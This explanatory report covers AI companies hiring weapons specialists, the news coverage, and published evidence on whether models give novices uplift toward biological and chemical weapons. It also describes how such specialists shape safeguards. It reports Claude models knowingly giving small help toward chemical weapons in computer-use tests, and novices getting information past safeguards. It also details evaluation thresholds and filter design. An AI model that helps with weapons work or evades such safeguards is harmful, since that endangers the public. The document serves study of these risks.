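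Several outlets attributed Hare's comment to more than one person. GMX wrote that "some experts" were concerned but named only Hare. The Jerusalem Post wrote, without naming Hare, that "researchers" had questioned the safety of the work. The technology site Silicon Canals printed Hare's exact words as a question that "tech researchers" had raised. A reader of several of these articles could easily have concluded that a group of scientists had objected, even though Hare's was the only objection anyone quoted. Hare's question still deserves an answer, but the coverage is poor evidence of what experts in general thought.

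A few outlets consulted the original advertisements. Capacity, which covers the telecoms industry, and Australia's Cyber Daily quoted both companies' listings. Sim noted in *Anthropic Seeks Weapons Expert Amid Growing AI Safety Concerns*, on the Scottish technology site DIGIT, that Anthropic's job seemed to be attracting relatively few candidates on LinkedIn. LinkedIn's figures would exclude anyone who applied elsewhere, and there are few chemical weapons specialists, so this doesn't show that specialists were reluctant to work for Anthropic.

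On 25 March, South Korea's Asia Business Daily published the broadest new reporting, *Offering Up to $600,000 a Year*, which extended the story to Microsoft, Google and Meta. It reported that Microsoft had run a specialised red team since 2023 to check that its AI could not give instructions for making biological or chemical weapons, and that Google had a dedicated biosecurity team. It also said Meta was hiring many biochemical experts to ask each model thousands of risky questions before release. The newspaper attributed these claims loosely to the IT industry and cited no job advertisements from the three companies. If the report was right, Anthropic and OpenAI were doing what their largest American competitors also did, and the March coverage of their advertisements made them look more unusual than they were.

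The newspaper also cited Lee Sangkeun, a professor of information security at Korea University. Lee thought the companies were trying to keep some safety limits while the war drew them in, and warned that offensive and defensive technologies tend to develop together.

In July, other outlets picked up Axios's story as they had earlier picked up the BBC's. The Next Web rewrote it on the day it appeared, and Politis' *Anthropic Hires 32 Experts to Stop Its Own AI From Causing Catastrophe* reported it in Cyprus. In Taiwan, TechNews' *Anthropic 招募「核武與生化武器」執法分析師，高薪求「攻擊者思維」專才* (2026) translated "enforcement analyst" with a Chinese term that normally refers to law enforcement. This made the analysts sound rather like police, although they would enforce Anthropic's own rules.

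### Skynet jokes and Anthropic's statement

Mashable gave the fullest account of the reaction on social media. It described some people who took the advertisement for a joke and others who thought of Cyberdyne Systems, the company in the *Terminator* films that accidentally invents Skynet, an AI that turns on humanity.

It is hard to tell how many people seriously believed that Anthropic wanted to make weapons. Mashable gave no numbers, and its examples are closer to nervous humour than to accusation. However, Anthropic's spokesperson and Mein-MMO, a German site read mostly for video game news, both seem to have expected the misunderstanding. The spokesperson stressed to Mashable that the company forbids using its technology to create weapons. Mein-MMO's *One of the largest AI companies worldwide is looking for weapon experts* assured readers that the vacancy was "not about arming".

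Mashable cleared it up by tracing the story from X back to LinkedIn, where the job description mentioned "preventing catastrophic misuse", and then asking Anthropic about it. The spokesperson replied that the company's usage policies forbid customers to design or develop weapons with its products. Those policies bind customers, so they don't rule out Anthropic designing weapons itself. The spokesperson also said, more usefully, that the job belonged to the Safeguards team. The advertised duties support this, since none of them involves making weapons.

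Mashable's article ended with another Skynet joke. The comparison is misleading because Skynet acts on its own, while the new manager would mainly deal with people who try to misuse a model.

Even so, people who followed AI news had some reason to connect Claude with chemical weapons. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), published on 11 February, covered a risk assessment in which Anthropic looked mostly at what its models might do without malicious instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly supported work towards chemical weapons "in small ways" in some tests where they operated a computer. Anthropic called the overall risk low but not negligible. Mein-MMO cited this story as background to the job, but described it as a warning about what might happen if protections failed. The February finding was more specific, and in one respect more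 worrying, because Anthropic had observed the behaviour in tests.

### What the coverage got wrong

Semafor wrote that the new hire would help "train" Claude, which was slightly inaccurate. Anthropic's listing does not include training among the job's duties, but engineers do train models to refuse certain requests, and a specialist's rules can shape that training.

Mistakes about why Anthropic was hiring mattered more. Somatirtha's *Anthropic Hires Chemical Weapons Expert Amid Pentagon Legal Clash*, on the Indian site Analytics Insight, attributed the timing to the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon. But Anthropic had already listed the job in January, so the lawsuit can't be why it created the job. The second listing, for New York, did go online at about the time of the Pentagon's decision, but its duties were the same as in January. Capacity's headline, in which Anthropic "scrambles"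 to avoid misuse, also suggests sudden alarm, though the vacancy was two months old.

Financial News quoted Anthropic as saying the recruitment was meant to stop AI from advising on dangerous technologies "in the first place". That sentence is in neither the advertisement nor the company's statement to Mashable. It may be a Korean paraphrase that became a quotation when translated back into English. The meaning is close to what Anthropic did write, but the wording is not reliable enough to quote as the company's own.

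The most confused account was gentic.news' *Anthropic Seeks Chemical Weapons Expert for AI Safety Team*, which credited a post on X. It called the job "CBRN Specialist, AI Safety" and said that Anthropic had a "Preparedness team", where the job was based, and a "Preparedness Framework". Both the team and the framework are OpenAI's. Anthropic's own framework, which links the dangers of its models to the protections it applies, is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The article could conceivably describe another vacancy, but it would still name the wrong company's team.

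Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists* wrongly applied the explosives in Anthropic's job title to OpenAI as well, as Semafor had. But unlike most coverage, it mentioned that OpenAI also wanted a threat modeller. The table lists this error and some others.

| Outlet | What it reported | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor and Digital Watch | Both companies wanted explosives experts | OpenAI's researcher needed no knowledge of explosives |
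| Sim | Anthropic required a doctorate | Anthropic preferred one but would accept a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience |
| Capacity | Anthropic wanted an "external expert" | The job was a permanent position on Anthropic's staff |
| The Asia Business Daily | Pay of up to $600,000, in the headline | The highest figure in the article itself is about $450,000 |
| The Next Web | "Mid-six-figure salaries" | The same article puts the pay in the mid to upper $200,000s |
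| Politis | Axios compared the listings to a catalogue of global threats | Axios made no such comparison; The Next Web had likened them to a threat assessment |

Most of these errors exaggerate the pay, the required qualifications or the urgency of the situation. None reverses the purpose of the jobs, so a reader who got past the headline would still have learned the main point.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

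The Jerusalem Post wrote that the companies wanted to prevent "military or catastrophic misuse", but Anthropic's advertisement mentions only catastrophic misuse. The addition of "military" is understandable, because Anthropic had been in the news for weeks over what the US military could do with Claude by the time the BBC published its report.

The dispute began as a contract negotiation. On 26 February, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department would only contract with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of people in the United States or fully autonomous weapons. According to Amodei, the department had threatened to label the company a supply chain risk and to force it to give way by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government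 direct private industry. He called these threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

The following day, President Trump announced on social media that the government would cancel its contract with Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after that. On 5 March the department announced the designation, which barred the department from using Anthropic's products and kept those products out of defence contracts. Mashable reported that the Pentagon had six months to phase the products out, and that some people there found Claude hard to give up.

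That phase-out helps to explain how the US military reportedly used Claude in a war that began just after the president had announced the break. SuperKalam's notes list the reported uses as identifying targets, assessing intelligence and simulating the results of air strikes. In a statement written before the war, Amodei confirmed that the department used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation and operational planning, but he didn't mention targets. The Jerusalem Post wrote that the Pentagon had built Claude into its systems despite "previously" designating the company a risk, but the integration came before the designation.

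When the BBC's story appeared, readers saw "Anthropic" and "chemical weapons" together during a war in which the company's model was reportedly helping to plan attacks. Indian coverage in particular presented the recruitment as part of the war; one of the three sentences in Agarwal's summary was about the war. Sim wrote that the war had intensified concern about AI giving people guidance on weapons. Public concern may have grown, but none of these articles offered evidence that the fighting had made such misuse more likely.

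Anthropic and the Defense Department had not publicly reconciled by mid-July, when Axios still described the company as having broken with the department and mentioned neither a settlement nor a court ruling. The six months that Mashable reported would have ended around the beginning of September.

### Was Anthropic being inconsistent?

Silicon Canals made the fullest case that Anthropic's positions, taken together, were contradictory, though it called each one "internally coherent" and did not accuse the company of hypocrisy. Anthropic opposed autonomous weapons, yet the US military was using Claude in operations related to Iran, through systems supplied by the data-analysis company Palantir. Anthropic was also hiring a weapons expert in the name of safety while suing the department that had called it a risk. Silicon Canals argued that money explained both the emphasis on safety and the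 defence work, because a reputation for safety attracts researchers and investors, and defence work brings in large, dependable revenue.

Anthropic's job advertisement and its dealings with the Pentagon contradict each other less than they seem to, because a contract with one known customer is separate from misuse by the public. Anthropic would have to guard against that misuse whether it sold to no armed forces or gave the Pentagon everything it asked for.

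Amodei had not claimed to oppose weapons in general, either. His February statement calls the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and accepts that fully autonomous ones may prove necessary. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered current AI too unreliable to power them, and Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making it more reliable. Somatirtha was therefore wrong to write that Anthropic's restrictions prevented military access to its systems, since Anthropic wanted to keep the military as a customer and ruled out only two uses.

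Silicon Canals wrote that Anthropic "did not seek" Claude's role in military operations. This understated how actively the company had sought military business, whatever it thought of the Iran war. Amodei had written that Anthropic "worked proactively" to supply the department and was the first developer of advanced models to put them on the government's classified networks.

Some of the criticism is still fair. Anthropic told Mashable that its policies forbid people to develop or design weapons with its products. The reported use in Iran doesn't obviously conflict with that statement, because choosing a target is not designing a weapon. But someone who heard that Anthropic forbids the use of Claude for weapons might be surprised to learn that Claude reportedly helped to select targets for them. Anthropic could have avoided some of this confusion if, when it answered questions about the job,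 it had explained how its rules for the public differ from its terms for the military.

The argument about reputation is harder to judge. Hiring a weapons expert may well help Anthropic look responsible, but the advertisement was an odd way to seek publicity. The company put the paragraph about preventing misuse near the bottom of the January listing, which attracted little attention for two months. When people noticed it in March, many found it alarming. It seems more likely that Anthropic placed the advertisement because it wanted to hire a chemist.

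Silicon Canals also worried that AI companies were taking specialists away from public bodies such as the OPCW, which can't match their salaries and would lose the expertise needed to check the companies' work. Axios likewise wrote in July that talent was "flocking to the private sector". Neither gave figures. Anthropic's advertisement supports the concern to some extent, because it named the OPCW, the IAEA and national laboratories as places where a good candidate might have worked. Hiring one policy manager would make little difference to any of them, but a whole industry recruiting from the same small field could, especially if The Asia Business Daily was right about Microsoft, Google and Meta.

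OpenAI escaped most of this criticism, though it too was recruiting for work on weapons risks while supplying the military. Any objection to doing both would apply equally to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Cyber Daily, OpenAI said its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, and had "more guardrails" than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. On paper, the two companies' limits were similar.

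### Why the OECD's monitor recorded a "hazard"

The classification is defensible under the OECD monitor's definition, which counts plausible future harm as a hazard. News about preventing a danger can therefore qualify as easily as news about causing one.

The entry's reasoning is weaker. It cites "the legal actions taken" as a sign that people recognised the threat of misuse, but Anthropic's lawsuit was about the Pentagon's designation and has no bearing on whether a chatbot could help someone make a chemical weapon. The software that wrote the entry had apparently processed an article that mentioned both subjects and conflated them. It also left out explosives, one of the two subjects in Anthropic's job title.

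The OECD marks the summary and the explanation as AI-generated, and warns on the page that the information should not be reported as the official view of the organisation or its members. A program classified the recruitment as a hazard by matching a news story to a definition, so the classification is not the OECD's own judgement.

In July, the day after the Axios story, OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026) again found a credible risk and noted that "no realized harm or incident is reported". It described all 32 openings as jobs for AI safety and security specialists. Anyone who counted the monitor's entries to judge whether AI was becoming more dangerous would therefore count Anthropic's recruitment twice, although neither entry records a new danger. The March entry is more useful as an index of the news coverage, because the monitor links it to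 the articles it was based on.

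## Why do the companies think a chatbot could help someone make such weapons?

Anthropic and OpenAI worry that some people who want to kill on a large scale lack only the skill, and that an AI model could supply it. By September 2026 both companies were treating their most capable models as if they could give a beginner serious help with a known biological or chemical weapon. The companies have good evidence that the models can provide a lot of relevant scientific knowledge, but it is much less clear that a beginner could use it to make a weapon. Nearly all the published evidence is about biology, even though the job that made news in March covered chemical weapons and explosives.

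### Ability and motive

Amodei gave the fullest account of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay he published on 26 January 2026. He had already been warning about AI and such weapons for years (Fortune, 2026).

Amodei credited the computer scientist Bill Joy with the idea that mass killing takes both motive and ability. Amodei thinks the two rarely occur together. Someone able to make a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the training and discipline. There have been exceptions, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. But Amodei argued that even these attackers could not make or obtain a contagious biological weapon.

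A sufficiently capable model could remove this protection by giving the loner the virologist's ability. Amodei worried less about isolated facts than about guidance. He compared the model to technical support that helps people fix a computer they don't understand, but over weeks or months. This is why the companies so often test whether a model can work out what went wrong in an experiment.

Amodei's argument also depends on the number of users. Suppose 100 million people use a model, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of carrying out a catastrophic attack with its help. The chance of at least one attack is then about 10 per cent in a year and 39 per cent over five years. These numbers are invented, and Amodei gave none. If the chance per person were a thousand times smaller, the five-year risk would be about one in 2,000. A tiny risk per person can therefore matter when there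 are many users, but nobody can measure it well enough to estimate the total.

Amodei did not expect attacks as soon as they became possible. "I would bet against that," he wrote. He was concerned about the risk "added up across millions of people and a few years". A few years without an attack would therefore not prove him wrong, which makes his prediction hard to test.

Amodei thought the best objection was one he had rarely heard: the people who would gain most from a model's help may never use it for a biological attack. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and would take months of patient work, which most disturbed people may be unable to sustain. Amodei called this "very flimsy protection", because motives change and organised terrorists can be patient. He is right that these obstacles are poor protection, but they are also a reason to think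 that there are far fewer dangerous users than violent people with access to a chatbot.

In its 2025 article on biological risk, Anthropic called such an attack a low-probability, high-impact scenario and said there was "healthy debate" inside the company about the size of the danger.

### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes two ways people could use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. In the first, individuals or small groups with limited resources produce a type of weapon that already exists. A novice would need the model to teach them how. In the second, a better-funded team, possibly including experts, develops a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. This team would use the model more like a group of leading scientists, to suggest ideas and improve designs.

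The two threats call for different safeguards. Anthropic expects that a novice trying to make a known weapon would need to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months. It therefore uses classifiers to block the relevant answers, and worries most about ways around them that would keep working throughout a project. If this assumption is right, a brief lapse matters less. The company admitted that it might be wrong, since someone could conceivably get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone.

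Questions about a novel weapon are harder to block because they can look like ordinary research. A filter broad enough to stop them would also stop many scientists working on medicines and vaccines. In February Anthropic had not extended its filters to all such questions, and it doubted that it could make the risk very low without unacceptable drawbacks for society. In June it accepted major drawbacks for one model, launching Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and citing concern that advanced models could speed up state weapons programmes. It kept a less restricted version of the model, Claude Mythos 5, for vetted users.

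In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones "low", with substantial uncertainty. The second rating is less reassuring, partly because the company had not yet worked out in detail how a model would help a team make novel weapons.

### The thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets two thresholds for the risk from chemical and biological (CB) weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, calls them CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons.

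OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has similar thresholds under different names. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model has "High" capability if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. Its capability is "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

A company can still release a model that crosses a threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, the developer of a model that reaches CB-1 should be able to make a strong case that using or stealing the model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. In practice, that requires safeguards that are hard to get around and good security for the model.

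Anthropic first applied its stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It described this as a precaution, because it had not shown that the model was dangerous but could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" of such help. It did the same with the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August.

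More than a year later, neither company had settled the question. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it was still difficult to say "with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, and OpenAI said that further laboratory studies might change its decision to treat GPT-6 Astra as High. Both companies apply stronger protections when they are unsure about a model, so those protections don't prove that the model could help someone build a weapon.

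### What the models know

The companies' simplest evidence comes from written tests. One that is widely used, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers how to fix problems in laboratory work with viruses. A model must identify every correct statement in a list to get credit. Thirty-six expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48 per cent in Anthropic's February report, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent in September.

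OpenAI used that test and three others to decide whether GPT-6 Astra had High capability. It compared the results with thresholds based on human experts' scores. Astra refused to answer some questions, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counted every refusal as correct.

| Test | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 56% | 63% |
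| Errors in published laboratory procedures, 108 questions | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down, 60 questions | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, 156 questions | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra had passed three of the four tests, but it passed the one on practical knowledge only if refusals are counted as correct answers. Counting them that way is a sensible method for finding the most a model might know, but a poor estimate of its actual knowledge, because Astra might have answered some of those questions wrongly. OpenAI was also considering retiring two of the tests, since models now score too well for the results to distinguish between them.

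Experts' judgements were more mixed. For its September system card, Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios using a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, and to rate its help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant that the model gave them nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 4 meant that it offered the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time, and no expert had yet given any model a 4.

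The reviewers also found serious mistakes. Some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some figures were guesses. Mythos 5.1 also made optimistic plans and revised them only when someone challenged it. People with relevant knowledge caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. This matters for CB-1 because it is about people with little training.

In a harmless exercise, Anthropic teamed biologists who had doctorates with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Teams with a plant disease specialist scored slightly better than teams of general microbiologists, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise suggests that a model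 can replace some specialist knowledge for trained scientists, but it gives little information about novices.

Both companies concluded in September that their models fell short of the threshold for helping to create novel weapons. GPT-6 Astra missed OpenAI's provisional mark on all four tests the company now uses to assess this, though it came fairly close on one, scoring 0.53 against 0.60. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 produced few original ideas and made mistakes that took real expertise to notice. Anthropic had been less certain in June, when it called its decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models and judged that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

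Anthropic and OpenAI make these decisions about their own products. They bring in outside experts and publish many of the results, but they choose the tests and interpret the scores. MCNAIR reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision on the online forum LessWrong and called for third-party tests and independent risk assessments.

### Do people do better with a model?

A model that scores well on tests may not help someone who doesn't know what to ask. To measure uplift, researchers give one group a model and the internet, give another only the internet, and compare how well they do.

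Anthropic ran trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. People using only the internet averaged 25 per cent. Those using Claude Sonnet 4 without safeguards averaged 42 per cent, and those using Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, or 2.53 times the internet-only score. Every plan written with Opus 4 contained critical failures. Anthropic applied the stronger protections even though the model fell short of its threshold of 2.8 times.

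Amodei wrote in his essay that models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. If he was referring to these trials, he overstated the result. The trials scored written plans, and a plan with two and a half times the marks is not necessarily two and a half times as likely to work, especially if it contains a critical failure.

The trial's result for Opus 4 was also getting old by February 2026, when Anthropic still used it as evidence about Opus 4.6, a more capable model. Anthropic said it reserves these expensive trials for models that might not need the stronger protections, because it has already decided to apply those protections to its most capable models. This saves money, but it gives the public less evidence about uplift from those models than from weaker ones.

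Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested a wider range of work. They gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with access to several leading models from mid-2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.63 to 6.87, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

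The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets where a comparison was possible. The conditions favored the novices, who had ample time, while the experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than with a novice using them. The novices evidently did not get the best answers the models could give, and may sometimes have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

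### Results from the laboratory

In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory study in which eight people attempted basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It saw no sign that Claude improved their results, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude. Anthropic took this as a hint that practical skill might be less of an obstacle than many experts believed, though the study had too few people and too easy a set of tasks to be strong evidence.

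The best evidence so far comes from a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together the tasks resembled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the researchers used a harmless virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

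Access to the models made no measurable difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. About 69 per cent of the people with models succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead on 21. They estimated from the combined results that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to making success 2.6 times as likely.

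So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to complete the core tasks. With the completion rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect from mid-2025 models but weak evidence against a modest one.

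Zhang and colleagues used models of the same generation, so the much larger effect they found is probably due to the different tasks. In the laboratory, the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences or materials, and these errors were hard for novices to notice. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

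The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. The trial appears to be the larger study that Anthropic said in 2025 it was co-sponsoring. Its results would not have helped an AI company that wanted frightening findings to publicise.

### Are materials and practical skill the real obstacles?

Sceptics argue that a would-be attacker's main problems are getting materials and doing the work, and that a chatbot can help only a little with either. According to Amodei, sceptics said in 2023 that all the necessary information was already on Google, and later that models could not help anyone through the whole process. He thinks they have made weaker claims as the models improved.

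The evidence supports him on the first point. Anthropic cites a 2023 experiment that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without models, but its own trials two years later found a large one. The sceptics have a stronger case on the second point. The laboratory trial comes closer than any other public study to testing whether models help novices with the physical work, and it found no improvement in completing the core tasks.

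Even that trial was easier in some ways than making a weapon. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory stocked with the right materials, and did not ask them to combine the tasks into a single project. A real attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and supplies without attracting attention. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and, by late 2026, use models much more capable than those in the trial.

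Anthropic replies that materials are becoming less of an obstacle in biology, because equipment is easier to get and custom genetic material is getting cheaper to order. Amodei cited a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that they should have questioned. He supports compulsory screening of such orders alongside safeguards on models. The argument is persuasive for biology, where poor screening weakens one of the barriers that the sceptics rely on, but it doesn't apply to weapons whose ingredients are hard to buy.

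In the trial, more than half of the people who had internet access but no AI model succeeded in growing cells, which experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher. The need for practical skill may therefore be a weaker barrier than sceptics suppose, but if people can learn that skill from online videos, a chatbot also adds less.

### Chemical, explosive and radiological weapons

Biological weapons are the strongest reason for concern because a disease, unlike a chemical, can pass from the people first attacked to many others. Anthropic considers chemical weapons less likely to cause a catastrophe of similar size, since an attacker would probably need to carry out many smaller attacks, giving the authorities a chance to intervene. Aum Shinrikyo's subway attack came nowhere near that scale, even though the group was organised and had skilled members.

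Companies have also published much less evidence about chemistry than about biology. OpenAI uses its biological tests to rate the whole biological and chemical category, so its High rating for GPT-6 Astra doesn't directly measure what the model could do with chemical weapons. All the automated weapons tests in Anthropic's September system card were biological, and its chemical evidence came from experts. Two thought Mythos 5.1 was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third found it very weak and gave it 0. With so few ratings, it is impossible to tell whether the model was inconsistent or the experts asked for different things.

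The most specific public finding about Claude and chemical weapons is that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help in some computer-use tests, as Axios reported in February 2026. The models' training is supposed to make them refuse, and here it failed. This is a reason to test what models do as well as what they write, but it is not evidence of uplift, because a model can knowingly help with something the user could easily have done alone. By September, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious computer tasks about as often as other recent Claude models, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often.

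The argument is different for explosives. Mining and demolition companies use them legally and a lot of information about them is public, so a chatbot may add less to what a determined person could find elsewhere. But bombings are far more common than chemical or biological attacks, so more people might try to use a chatbot for help. One bombing would probably do much less harm than a pandemic, so the argument is more about preventing many possible attacks than a single enormous one.

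The February risk report and both companies' September system cards set no separate threshold for explosives and give no results for them. The policy manager Anthropic was trying to hire would have designed tests for explosives.

The main obstacle to making a dirty bomb is getting the radioactive material. Governments license and guard the most dangerous sources, and a chatbot cannot supply one. Advice might still help someone who already had access to a source. When Anthropic introduced its stronger protections in 2025, it said they covered radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. The thresholds it was using in 2026 covered only chemical and biological weapons.

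## How does a specialist's knowledge become a safeguard?

A specialist writes down which questions are harmless, which are dangerous and why, and engineers build those judgements into tests, training and filters. In tests, the best filters now stop most attempts to get round a model's training and add little to the cost of running the model. But dangerous requests are so rare that nearly all alarms are false, and in biology the companies have blocked a lot of legitimate work.

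Many large cold stores use ammonia, a toxic gas, as a refrigerant. Suppose three people ask a chatbot how dangerous a leak would be and how quickly everyone would have to get out. One is a student writing an essay on industrial safety, and another is an engineer who runs a cold store. The third has just written that they want to hurt the people who work in one.

### The policy and the graded list

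A safeguard starts with the usage policy, but the policy is too general for a machine to apply. A ban on helping with chemical weapons doesn't specify how a model should respond to a question about ammonia. Many ordinary chemicals can injure people, and some have been used as weapons. Water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine, for example, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War. A specialist has to decide which substances and which kinds of help the ban covers.

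The specialist then sorts possible requests into a graded list. For ammonia, a simple version might look like this.

| Type of request | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook chemistry | Why ammonia dissolves so easily in water | Answer everyone |
| Safety information | What a leak does to people and when to leave | Answer everyone |
| Professional detail | Where to put gas detectors in a particular building | Answer unless the conversation gives cause for concern |
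| Forbidden help | How to injure people with the gas | Refuse everyone |

An engineer without chemistry training might restrict a description of what ammonia does to the lungs because it sounds more alarming than a question about detectors. A specialist knows that the description appears on any ammonia safety sheet and would give an attacker almost no help.

OpenAI bases training data, tests and monitoring on the same lists, which keeps the three consistent but lets one mistake affect all of them. If the specialist wrongly puts a dangerous topic in the "answer everyone" row, the model will learn to answer, the filter will learn to ignore it, and both will pass a test based on the same list. Outside testers who write their own questions are more likely to notice the mistake.

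### Test questions and marking guides

Specialists write the test questions and a guide to marking the answers, because engineers can easily count how often a model refuses but find it much harder to tell whether an answer would have helped anyone.

Under the guide, an answer to the ammonia question might gain marks for telling people to leave at once and call the emergency services. It would lose marks for giving a wrong safety limit, or for demanding proof of the user's occupation first, since that could delay someone standing near a leak. For a request in the forbidden row, the guide would identify the details that matter, so that an answer that politely refused but then gave them would still fail.

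OpenAI's 2025 tests of ChatGPT agent show how this works with real weapons questions. OpenAI wrote long-answer questions and detailed marking guides with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security. An older OpenAI model marked the answers, a biosecurity expert checked its marks, and OpenAI adjusted the guides and the automatic marker in response. For another test, the two organisations wrote questions about practical knowledge that people outside a field would struggle to find, and kept them unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training.

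Specialists also supply the human scores that a company uses to judge its model. Nineteen scientists with doctorates took OpenAI's test on errors in published laboratory procedures. Their median score was 42 per cent and their consensus score was 54 per cent, which OpenAI later used as its threshold for GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored below that threshold, but with refusals counted as correct, it would have passed a threshold set at the scientists' median score.

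Models now do some of the specialist's work. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper on filters, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used language models both to write the marking guides and to apply them. They counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many of the guide's criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. This lets a company mark hundreds of thousands of answers, but any criterion the models leave out will not count, even if a chemist would consider it important.

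### Training the model on when to answer

Developers next train the model on examples of requests and suitable replies. The specialist decides which replies are suitable for different people. Anthropic also removes some dangerous material from the data its models learn from.

The student should get a clear account of the danger and advice to leave immediately. The engineer should get that too, and can then ask about alarms, ventilation and emergency plans. The model should refuse the third person, who has said they intend to hurt people, and might encourage them to talk to someone.

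If the third person had not mentioned their motive, they would have received the same answer as the student, but it would have given them almost no uplift. If they then asked how to cause a leak, the request would fall in the forbidden row, whatever job they claimed to have.

A developer can also adjust the boundary for particular people. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Under such a system, the third person might later lose access to answers that the student could still get. OpenAI also reported that Astra handled unsafe requests better than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones.

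Training does not make a model reliable enough to do without other protections. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test of prompts about violent crime, run without the company's filters. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, avoided forbidden output 93.4 per cent of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5.5 at 94.0 per cent. OpenAI built the test from cases that its models already handled badly, so failures are much rarer in ordinary use. But someone planning an attack might well keep trying until one occurred.

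### Classifiers

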